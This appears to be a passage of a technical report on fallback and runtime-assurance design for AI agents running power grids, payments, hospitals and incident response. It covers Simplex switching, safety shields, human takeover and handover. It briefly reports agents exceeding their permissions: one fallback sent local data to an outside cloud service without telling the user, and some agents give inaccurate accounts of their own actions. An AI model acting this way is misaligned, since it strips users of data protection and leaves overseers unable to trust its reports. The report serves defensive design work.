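Neither design has had a full test. Tong and colleagues found that switching between levels took less than 60 seconds, data summaries at level 1 took less than 100 milliseconds, and rule-based scheduling at level 2 took less than 500 milliseconds. Level 2 is the best-supported fallback because its scheduler had already run the telescope for two and a half years. But the team has not compared the local model with the remote one, because the station lacks the hardware to run the local model. In full production, they plan to cut the telescope off from outside networks and use the local model all the time, so the least-tested option would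 become the main controller.

Most of their other tests replayed archived images to measure how well the system recognised clouds, wind and active regions of the Sun, so they provide little evidence about fallback. Tong and colleagues go too far in concluding that an agent failure can never make the telescope less capable than its old scheduler because separate software checks every command. The checks enforce physical limits, but a physically safe command can still make the telescope observe the wrong thing during a solar flare. Cruzes presents the data-centre design as a reference architecture, not as a tested system.

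### Never widen the agent's permissions

A fallback can create a danger if it gives the agent new powers. For example, engineers might let the agent skip an approval when the approver is unreachable, or run the backup program from an administrator's account so that it works in any emergency. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of security in voice-controlled agents, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) write that a fallback may reduce functions but "should not expand authority". It also should not bypass confirmation, weaken privacy or act on outdated information.

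In symbols, if P₀ is the set of permissions in normal operation and P₁, P₂ and so on are the sets at each lower step, then

P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …

so that each set contains only permissions from the one before. A permission has to include its conditions. "Switch a line after the dispatcher approves" and "switch a line" are different permissions, and replacing the first with the second breaks the rule even though the action is the same. The rule limits the agent and not the people who take over from it, so a dispatcher may disconnect customers at step 5 although the agent never could.

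Permissions also cover where data may go. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-automation test in which an agent's fallback sent local data to an outside cloud service without notifying the user. A hospital or utility that chose a local model to keep its data on site could lose that protection in the same way while its staff were busy with the original fault.

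The short list of actions in Cruzes's design is a borderline case. When the simulation fails, the agents can take fewer actions than before, but they can take those few without the usual check. Under a strict reading, that widens their permissions. The operator could avoid this by deciding in advance that these actions never need the check. If that seems too risky in normal operation, the agents should not take them unchecked during a fault either.

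An agent that loses a connection should also lose the permissions that depend on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a robot lose any capability that depends on a missing link or an expired authorisation, while local functions such as balance and braking continue. For the grid agent, losing contact with the dispatcher should suspend every command that needs the dispatcher's approval, while the local voltage regulators keep working.

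## Switching automatically to a simpler controller

Some steps on a degradation ladder must start before a person could respond, so software has to make the switch. The best-developed method is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. It lets a capable but unverified controller run a process for as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep the process safe. Engineers call the wider family of methods *runtime assurance*, because the safety checks happen while the system runs.

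### The three components

The *advanced controller* is the AI, or any other controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify. The *baseline controller* is simple and well verified. It runs the process less efficiently but can keep it safe. The *decision module* reads the measurements at fixed intervals and selects which controller runs the equipment.

The safety proof covers only the baseline controller and the decision module. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that an operator can therefore install a new version of the AI without repeating the proof, but still needs some confidence in the AI itself.

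The baseline controller should also differ from the AI in design. *GURU* (2026), which applies Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents, notes that the main concern about shared failures in nuclear plants is a software fault common to every identical copy. A second copy of the agent's language model would be a poor baseline controller for the same reason.

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish admissible states from recoverable ones. An *admissible* state satisfies every safety limit at that moment. A *recoverable* state is an admissible state from which the baseline controller can keep the process within those limits from then on. For example, a car travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with 10 metres to go, has not hit anything, so its state is admissible. If its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second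 every second, it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so its state is not recoverable, and a decision module that waited until now to switch would be too late.

### Why the switch keeps the process safe

The proof is by induction over control steps. Suppose the process is in a recoverable state at one check. If the decision module leaves the AI in control, it has verified that even the AI's worst action would leave the process recoverable at the next check. If the module switches to the baseline controller, that controller keeps the process recoverable by definition. The process is therefore recoverable at the next check in both cases, and the same reasoning applies at every later check. Because every recoverable state is admissible, the process never breaks a limit.

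This argument holds however the AI works, even if the AI chooses the worst possible action every time. But it depends on six assumptions, and each could fail on a power grid.

| Assumption | How it could fail on a grid |
|---|---|
| The process starts in a recoverable state | Engineers connect the AI while a line is already overloaded |
| The baseline controller can keep every recoverable state recoverable | It relies on a battery that runs empty |
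| The model covers the worst change possible in one step | A neighbouring line trips and its load moves over at once |
| Measurements are right within a known error | A meter at the substation is faulty |
| The decision module and baseline controller run on time | They share a computer with the AI, and it crashes |
| The switch takes effect within the assumed delay | A slow communications link holds up the command |

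### A worked example

Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts (MW) and the AI can raise its flow by at most 4 MW a minute. The decision module checks the flow once a minute. The baseline controller needs one minute to take effect, and during that minute the AI's earlier commands may still raise the flow. If L is the limit, r the fastest rise, d the delay and t the time between checks, then

recoverable limit = L − r × d = 100 − 4 × 1 = 96 MW

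switching threshold = L − r × (d + t) = 100 − 4 × 2 = 92 MW

At 92 MW or below, the AI can keep control, because the flow cannot pass 96 MW before the next check. In the worst case, the flow is at 96 MW at that check, the module switches, and the flow reaches 100 MW just as the baseline controller takes effect. Above 92 MW, the module has to switch at once, because the next check might be too late.

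Suppose the delay is really three minutes. The module may still let the flow reach 96 MW before it switches, and the flow can then rise by another 12 MW, to 108 MW. Even if the module switches just above 92 MW, the flow could end above 104 MW. The module has followed its rule, but the rule is based on the wrong delay. With the true delay, the recoverable limit is 88 MW and the threshold is 84 MW, so each extra minute of delay reduces the AI's usable capacity by 4 MW.

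Measurement error lowers the threshold in the same way. If the meter could read 3 MW too low, the original threshold falls from 92 to 89 MW. No threshold is safe if the meter's maximum error is unknown, as at the suspect substation.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an optimistic model can matter. A wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path while the researchers repeatedly reversed the advanced controller's steering. The decision module predicted where the robot would be after a set number of 0.05-second steps, and switched away from the advanced controller if no baseline controller could recover from there. The table gives the largest deviation from the path in metres.

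| Steps predicted | Idealised simulation | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 | not tested | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 15 | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

In the idealised simulation, which used the same equations as the safety proof, a one-step prediction was enough in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, only the 15-step prediction kept every configuration within the limit. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. The researchers found the larger margin by testing, so the real robot's safety depended on that testing as well as on the proof. With a neural network driving and a 12-step prediction, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres in three runs and needed about one brief intervention per run.

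### Filters, live predictions and checked plans

An *action filter* changes a command only as much as safety requires. If the AI asks to change the flow by a, and x is the present flow, the filter sends the change u that solves

minimise (u − a)² subject to x + u ≤ 96

When the flow is at 94 MW, the filter reduces a requested increase of 4 MW to 2 MW. Plain Simplex would have handed the whole process to the baseline controller at that point. The filter intervenes less, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Jäger and colleagues warn that with several limits at once, the problem may have no solution, or the software may find one too late.

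The module can also use *reachability* calculations to work out what is recoverable from present conditions. It simulates the AI's proposed action followed by the baseline controller's response, and accepts the action only if the simulated process stays within its limits and ends in a condition already known to be safe. Suppose the AI raises the flow by charging batteries, and one afternoon they are so full that it can add only 1 MW a minute. The threshold could then rise from 92 to 98 MW.

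When the future is uncertain, the module has to calculate the range of states the process might reach. Errors in that range build up with each step, so a long prediction can cause needless switches. The calculation may also not finish before the next decision. Jäger and colleagues did the calculation beforehand, which took about 100 minutes for each baseline controller, so the robot only had to look up the results. The look-up took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

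Several agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together, for example if two of them load the same line. Mehmood and colleagues' distributed version of Simplex divides the shared safety condition equally among the agents. On the example line, each of two agents could then raise the flow by 2 MW a minute. They don't have to agree on every command, but neither can use any part of the other's share that is left unused.

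For some processes, nobody can verify a baseline controller beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the controller's plans during operation instead. The AI proposes a command, and the baseline controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with the AI's command and is meant to end in a safe state. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the next sequence is unsafe or arrives late, the module continues with the stored one.

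The induction is now over plans, because the process starts with a safe plan and the module only replaces it with another safe plan, so the module always has a safe plan to follow. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks caused a collision when they flew without the checks, but the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart with the checks in place.

A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would make the AI useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem about when the AI keeps control throughout. All of the AI's commands must be recoverable, the baseline controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan.

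Their method still needs an accurate model of the process. It also requires a plan to remain safe if its last command is repeated forever. A car can meet this condition by parking, but a grid operator can't meet it while demand is rising. The operator could at best prove that a plan is safe for a limited period, such as the time a dispatcher needs to take over.

### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

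Operational F-16 fighters use a system of this kind, though the advanced controller is a human pilot. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it performed one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a hard pull-up. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

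According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". Preventing collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. Engineers used the results to set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, later than an alert pilot would.

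Auto GCAS also stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. That is reasonable when a capable pilot is usually flying, but the same rule would leave an unsupervised AI agent with no protection. The system has an easier task than a grid's decision module, because the ground does not move and engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls.

The use of Auto GCAS is still spreading. The US Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel's F-16s will soon have it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

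### A safety shield on a simulated grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a related design on simulated power grids. The AI was a reinforcement-learning controller that could disconnect a line or do nothing. A *safety shield* simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98 percent of its rating. Malik also tested a two-level controller, in which a high-level policy chose how to rearrange the network and a lower layer carried out the choice.

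Each run ended after 200 steps or when the grid collapsed. In the stress test, Malik forced a line out of service. The controllers then ran a much larger grid without retraining. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the average peak line load as a share of the line's rating.

| Controller | Small grid, normal | Small grid, line outage | Large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 164 steps, 92% | 50 steps, 121% | 200 steps, 88% |
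| Learned, with shield | 188 steps, 89% | 158 steps, 114% | not reported |
| Safety-only (shield without two-level policy) | 102 steps, 96% | not reported | 200 steps, 91% |
| Two-level, no shield | not reported | not reported | 200 steps, 98% |
| Two-level, with shield | not reported | 200 steps, 85% | 200 steps, 87% |

After an outage, the shield tripled the learned controller's survival, but lines still peaked at 114 percent of their rating on average. The shield could not enforce the limits, which Malik calls hard invariants. It could block a harmful action, but doing nothing instead does not relieve a line that is already overloaded. In Simplex terms, the design had no real baseline controller and no set of recoverable states.

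The two-level controller with a shield did best, probably mostly because of its two-level policy. The shield vetoed only 0.25 of its actions per run in the stress test, compared with 23.6 for the simpler learned controller. However, there are no results for the two-level policy alone after an outage, so the effects of the policy and the shield can't be separated. On the large grid, even the unshielded controllers survived all 200 steps, but the shield reduced the two-level controller's peak load from 98 to 87 percent.

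On the small grid, the safety-only controller chose actions at random, and the shield removed the unsafe ones. This controller lasted 102 steps in normal conditions, fewer than the learned controller without a shield. A sequence of actions can still lead to collapse even if each action passes a one-step check.

These results come from 20 to 30 runs per test on the small grid, all in a simulator that gave the controller complete measurements. A real shield would have to predict flows from an imperfect model and imperfect readings. Predicting only one step ahead is also not enough to catch an overload that develops slowly. The paper gives the shield's threshold as both 98 and 100 percent, and it says the large grid has 118 connection points but only 59 lines, which is too few to connect them all.

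### Switching back

Returning control to the AI needs a separate rule from switching away from it. Suppose the decision module on the example line switches to the baseline controller above 92 MW and back to the AI below 92 MW. The AI raises the flow from 89 to 93 MW, so the module switches. The flow reaches 97 MW before the baseline controller takes effect. The baseline controller then lowers the flow by 4 MW a minute, to 93 and then 89 MW. The AI takes over again and raises the flow to 93 MW, which restarts the cycle. The line never exceeds its limit, but control switches between them about thirty times an hour.

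Engineers call this rapid alternation *chatter*. It wears out equipment and interrupts other components. It can also make a process unstable even if either controller alone would keep it stable, because neither runs long enough to settle it.

As on the degradation ladder, the remedy is to make the condition for returning to the AI stricter than the condition for leaving it. The distributed design by Mehmood and colleagues switches to the baseline controller when an unrecoverable state is one step away, and switches back only when it is more than m steps away. On the example line, the baseline controller takes over when the flow is within 4 MW of the recoverable limit of 96 MW. With m = 5, the AI regains control only when the flow is more than 5 × 4 = 20 MW below that limit, or under 76 MW. The AI would then need at least four minutes to push the flow past 92 MW again. A larger m makes switches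 rarer but keeps the process under the less efficient controller for longer.

The best gap between the two thresholds depends on the process. Jäger and colleagues varied their return threshold from 80 to 100 percent of a small central region and found no consistent effect on how far the robot strayed. Even at 100 percent, the return threshold lay well inside the recoverable states, so the two thresholds were already far apart. Hobbs and colleagues describe the output of filters as smooth, but Jäger and colleagues warn that noise near a limit can still switch a filter's constraint on and off rapidly.

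If the AI has a lasting fault, a wide gap slows the cycle but doesn't stop it. An AI that always pushes the line towards 95 MW will trigger the fallback again each time it regains control. A *latched* design therefore keeps the baseline controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person giving approval. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, which suits a brief emergency. One successful call to the model is enough for the solar telescope to switch back, but it would not show that the model's commands are sound.

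### Where no physical model defines "recoverable"

Simplex needs both a model that predicts the next state and a baseline controller that can keep the process within its limits. Many tasks for language-model agents have neither. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that shields require knowledge of how actions affect safety, a requirement these agents' environments don't meet. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to language-model agents an open question.

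Payments are the closest to the physical case because money is countable. Suppose a bank can tolerate a loss of £100,000, an agent can send at most £10,000 a minute, and blocking it takes two minutes. With a check every minute, the same formulas give a recoverable limit of £80,000 in unverified payments and a switching threshold of £70,000. The baseline controller on the power line can lower the flow, but blocking the agent does not bring any money back, so the limit works like a budget that the agent can use up. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to self-driving cars by checking whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to complete the mission.

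A budget limits the total loss but does not check whether a particular payment is right. A £5,000 transfer to a fraudster could fall well within it. Written rules can catch some of these errors, such as by requiring an identity check before a refund. Bensalem and colleagues cite Agent-C, a system that perfectly enforced rules about the order of actions on retail and airline tasks. But an agent can follow such rules and still refund a customer who has no right to the money.

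Clinical paperwork has no quantity that rises towards a limit. If an agent leaves an allergy out of a discharge summary, nothing measurable changes in the hospital, and the harm may come weeks later, when another doctor prescribes the drug. Ordinary software can copy allergies directly from the patient's record and compare each drug with the medication list, but every check will pass if the record itself lacks the allergy. Zheng and colleagues describe the general problem of reasoning that is formally correct but relies on a wrong model of the world.

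The hospital can recover from a bad draft until someone signs it or acts on it. Software can therefore enforce a rule that no summary leaves without a signature, but it has no threshold like 92 MW for detecting that a draft is becoming dangerous. A detector of unfamiliar inputs could trigger a switch, but it would miss errors in summaries of routine cases because it only measures how unusual the patient is.

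Some designs keep an independent check on the AI but give up the guarantee. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes advice for an industrial plant, and a separate evaluator decides whether the advice is eligible and records the first test the advice fails. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a gate in front of agents' changes to cloud systems. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is sound remains probabilistic.

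Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks because the necessary information arrives at different times. The first compares the plan with the request and the rules, the second checks that the agent is certified for the present conditions, and the third monitors the action itself. If the layers work 99, 98 and 97 percent of the time, all three work together at least 94 percent of the time, because their chances of failure add up to 6 percent. This guarantee is much weaker than the Simplex proof, and operators would have to estimate the three figures from runs that are not independent.

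*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no physical model and relies instead on the AI's learned estimate of how well the task is going. The AI acts whenever that estimate exceeds its previous best by a set amount. Otherwise the fallback usually acts, though the AI may still act with a probability that shrinks over time. If the estimate can rise by at most 100 points and each improvement must be at least 5, the AI can take control this way no more than 20 times. Eventually only the fallback acts, so the system reaches its goal with at least the probability guaranteed for the fallback.

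This guarantee covers only reaching a goal, so the system may still break safety limits on the way. It also requires a fallback that reliably reaches the goal from any starting point. For a disputed payment or a discharge summary, the closest equivalent is usually a person.

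## Handing control to people and taking it back

A person can serve as the fallback only by taking control before harm occurs. That takes four stages: noticing that the agent needs help, understanding the state of the process, deciding what to do, and acting. The handover works only if

detection + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time before harm

Detection counts because the clock starts at the fault and not at the alarm. Acting includes the time the equipment takes to respond.

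The dispatcher must relieve the overloaded line within fifteen minutes. Suppose the alarm takes two minutes to fire, and an average dispatcher then needs one minute to notice it, six to understand the situation, two to decide and one to act. The total is twelve minutes, which leaves three to spare. A dispatcher who takes 50 percent longer at every stage brings the total to seventeen, and by then the line may have overheated or tripped. Operators should therefore plan for a slow takeover instead of an average one. A dispatcher who faces several handovers at once will be slower still.

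### Takeover times in cars

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in automated driving, which this report treats as conventional automation, not as an AI agent. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in simulators. Takeover time was measured from the takeover request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average times for the 520 test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

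| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Driver holds a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes are closed | +1.19 s |
| Driver watches or reads something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Car issues a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Driver has already taken over once | −1.00 s |
| Request uses sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

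The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover times depend partly on choice and not only on ability.

The average takeover time also understates how long slower drivers need. In one study, the car counted down 60 seconds and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. A driver one standard deviation slower than average would have needed about 29 seconds. When drivers only had to brake for a red stop sign, the average was 0.87 seconds and the standard deviation 0.24. Across the studies, the spread grew with the average (a correlation of 0.82), so slower handovers also tended to be less predictable. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that collisions come from the outliers, and that the analysis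 measured how fast drivers took over but not how well.

### A request followed by a safe stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane without driver input at up to 130 kilometres per hour. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it follows a fixed sequence that does not rely on the driver responding.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
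|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, suspends films and other activities on its screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning, with vibration |
| From 10 seconds | If the driver has not taken over, starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*: it slows down with hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| At standstill | Switches the system off and stays put until the driver moves it |

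A car travelling at a steady 130 kilometres per hour covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds between the request for help and the start of the manoeuvre. Braking to a stop at the normal maximum rate takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The automation therefore has to keep working for at least 19 seconds and more than 500 metres after the request. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

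The car also checks beforehand that somebody can respond. It must find at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the driver takes hold of the wheel after being asked to take over, the system confirms that the driver is paying attention before it hands over control. An agent in a control room could similarly ask the dispatcher to acknowledge a prompt from time to time, and switch to a more cautious mode if nobody answers.

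### Control rooms and wards

Takeover times measured in cars are a poor guide to how long people need in a control room. A driver who looks up sees the road and nearby traffic, feels the effect of steering almost at once, and can usually stop the car. A power grid dispatcher can't stop the grid and has to work out its state from many screens. Some of the information may not be on any screen, such as a command the agent sent three minutes ago that has yet to take effect. Similarly, a nurse who takes over an infusion needs to know how much of the drug the patient has received and how the patient responded.

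Takeover times have rarely been measured in control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This was a custom, not a measured minimum, and operators in an emergency would manage with less. But it is several hundred times as long as the average driver takes to take over from an automated car.

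More recent work measures *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, describes simulator training for four utilities at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The trainer questioned grid operators during simulated events and scored their awareness from 1 to 5. The team now plans to record which displays an operator opens after an event and compare them with the best sequence:

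content accuracy = steps in both / (steps in both + extra steps + missed steps)

An operator who opens four of five recommended displays and two unnecessary ones scores 4 / (4 + 2 + 1), or 57 percent. This score could show where the understanding stage goes wrong, but Fallon gives no takeover times, so a utility that needs them would have to time its own dispatchers.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

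Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, including the failures they did not foresee. When the operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator needs to take unusual actions and have more skill than normal. But an operator who has only been watching has had less practice than one who runs the process every day. Unpractised operators tend to overcorrect, which makes the process swing around its target, and they then can't easily tell whether the fault or their corrections are causing the swings.

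Even an operator whose skills are fresh lacks current knowledge of the process when taking over from the automation. According to Bainbridge, people who control a process by hand work from predictions and half-formed plans, not raw readings, and it takes time to develop those predictions and plans. Asking the operator to monitor the automation does not solve this, because people can only keep their attention on a display for about half an hour when little happens on it.

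Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot corrected for a failing engine, so the pilots did not notice until the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet. Bainbridge opposed graceful degradation in computers for this reason and wanted them to "fail obviously". A degradation ladder meets that objection only if the system alerts its operators at every step.

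Experiments support the part of the argument about current knowledge. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system (software that applies rules taken from human experts), which then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. The most likely cause of the loss was the change from working out an answer to checking the system's.

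Kaber and Endsley asked 30 students to clear targets from a screen under ten levels of automation. In some trials, the computer handed over full control for a minute at three random moments. Students cleared the most targets when the computer helped carry out their choices but left the planning to them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which also reports on 30 people, found that people recovered less well from automation failures when they had not been carrying out the task themselves. The arrangement that works best in normal operation may therefore prepare people poorly for a handover. The tasks were short and simple, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a control room.

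### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the inconsistent data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The final report by BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructs what followed.

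| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot says "I have the controls", then pulls the nose up. The speed on the left display falls from about 275 to 60 knots, and the stall warning sounds briefly twice |
| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds, then reads out system messages in a disorganised way |
| 31 s | The left display shows a valid speed again. The aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots |
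| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

This was a fast takeover by the measure used in the driving studies. The copilot noticed the disconnection and took the controls almost at once, but neither pilot understood the situation. BEA found that the crew did not connect the missing speeds with the procedure for that fault and never diagnosed the stall. It attributed the violent control movements partly to startle and emotional shock, the Flight Safety Foundation reports. The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the aircraft would probably have flown on safely if the pilots had held its attitude and thrust steady.

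The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the airspeed readings were invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. Anyone designing alarms for an agent should check for cases where the correct action seems to cause the alarm.

The handover came at the worst moment, as it would at the suspect substation, because automation disengages when its measurements contradict each other. The person who takes over then has to work from the same contradictory measurements.

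### AI agents as first responders

When an online service fails, an engineer on call usually investigates. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026), who is building a product that does this, wants AI agents to respond first, fix what they can and page an engineer only for something new, "with the evidence already assembled". Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that agents will handle many incidents well until they meet one they can't solve and make it worse by trying to fix it. Hochstein expects people to get involved only then, when they will have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more.

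*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, largely agrees with Tane. It calls artificially preserving manual intervention skills "counterproductive" and argues that engineers should design the agents' limits instead. Yet at the second-highest of its five levels of autonomy, people still handle novel incidents. These are Bainbridge's hardest cases, and the engineers would face them without the practice that routine incidents used to provide. The highest level automates novel incidents too, which removes the problem only if the agents rarely fail at them. Google also requires that people can interrupt any agent action and that tools can show an action's effects beforehand. Both would help in Hochstein's scenario.

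Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a more cautious arrangement. The company's model, Claude, investigates failures in the system that tests and releases Anthropic's software. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, so in half of incidents an engineer who waited for it would wait longer than that. Claude most often proposes a fix as a code change, which an engineer reviews and releases. Anthropic sells Claude, and the paper gives no controlled comparison with engineers working alone.

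Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, but its mechanism is plausible. Most of the danger comes from the changes the agents make. An agent that only reads logs leaves no changes for the engineer to sort out, and it can still save them much of the searching. If the agent may also make changes, the operator could allow one attempted fix and page a person if it fails. The surrounding software should also stop every agent working on the incident before the person starts.

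### What a handover message should contain

A good handover message covers six things. In the example below, the readings became inconsistent at 16:31 and the dispatcher receives the message at 16:37.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time left | The line may trip at 16:46 if the high reading is right |
| Options | Call the technician at the substation, then decide by 16:42; or reduce load on the line now. Switching lines could overload the neighbouring line |
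| Current state | One meter shows the line at 110 percent of its rating; its temperature suggests about 95. Voltages are normal |
| What the agent did | 16:32: stopped energy trading. 16:34: raised battery output by 10 megawatts, confirmed |
| What is half done | 16:35: told a generator to set its output to 40 megawatts. No reply; the command may still take effect until 16:45 |
| Why it stopped | Power in and power out disagree at the substation, and the agent cannot tell which meter is wrong |

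The deadline and the options come first because the dispatcher may not have time to read further. The message should separate measurements from the agent's guesses. Google's agents must log the signals they used, the explanations they considered, their reasons and their confidence. That log is useful for a later investigation but too long for someone with nine minutes. Anthropic revised the format of its status reports several times before they were readable, so an operator should test the message on the people who will receive it.

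The surrounding software should keep this message up to date during normal operation, since an agent that has crashed can't write one. The list of actions should come from the software's own records, because an agent's account of what it did can be wrong, as Li's tests of duplicate commands showed.

The person taking control needs to accept it explicitly. On Air France 447, one copilot took control without announcing it, the other took it back the same way, and later both moved their sticks at once. A dispatcher should confirm "I have control of the region", after which the software blocks the agent's commands. Until the dispatcher confirms, the functions that can still be trusted should keep running, as an automated car keeps driving during the ten seconds it gives its driver to take over.

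### When automation should act first

If people cannot take over in time, the fallback should be automation that does not depend on the agent, because a better message or a louder alarm will not help much. Bainbridge wrote that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that the process should not be built if such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable. For slightly slower failures, software can take the first few actions and a well-practised operator can do the rest.

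This argument is strong wherever the slowest plausible takeover would last longer than the time before harm. But besides a verified baseline controller, the operator needs power, computing and communications that the agent does not share, and sensors that work on a different physical principle from the agent's. On Air France 447, the left display and the standby instrument were wrong at the same time, so a backup controller that relied on the same kind of probe would have done no better than the autopilot. The backup also needs enough energy and reserve to hold a safe state until people are ready to take over.

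Engineers can meet these conditions for voltage control or a car's emergency stop. For a disputed payment or a discharge summary, software can only hold the item until a person is free. Automatic action and human takeover also work well together. The UN's sequence gives the driver a chance to take over and stops the car if the driver does not. A grid could let local controls steady the voltage while the dispatcher studies the line. The dispatcher would then take over a stable process and need less time to understand the situation.

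### Returning control to the agent

The agent should not decide when to resume. Under the UN regulation, a car that has finished a minimum-risk manoeuvre cannot reactivate the system until someone restarts the engine. Even then, the driver must switch it on deliberately, and the car must confirm that the driver is available, its self-check found no fault, its data recorder works and road conditions are suitable.

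In a control room, two people should probably approve returning control to the agent. An engineer confirms that the cause of the handover is known and fixed, and the dispatcher confirms that the service is steady enough for another change of control. The agent can return in stages, first reading data and making recommendations, then sending a few low-risk commands, and finally regaining its full permissions. Google introduces new agents in a similar way, requiring human approval at first and giving them more autonomy as they prove reliable.

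Before the agent resumes work, it needs an accurate record of what people did in its absence. Suppose a ward runs on paper for two hours and a nurse gives a dose at 14:10. If the agent restarts at 16:00 from its old records, it will still list that dose as due and may prompt another nurse to give it again. Staff have to enter the manual records first, with the original times, and check them against something independent, such as the count of remaining doses or the actual position of a switch. They also have to cancel any old commands still queued. If the records disagree, a person should resolve the discrepancy before the agent acts on the patient or equipment concerned.

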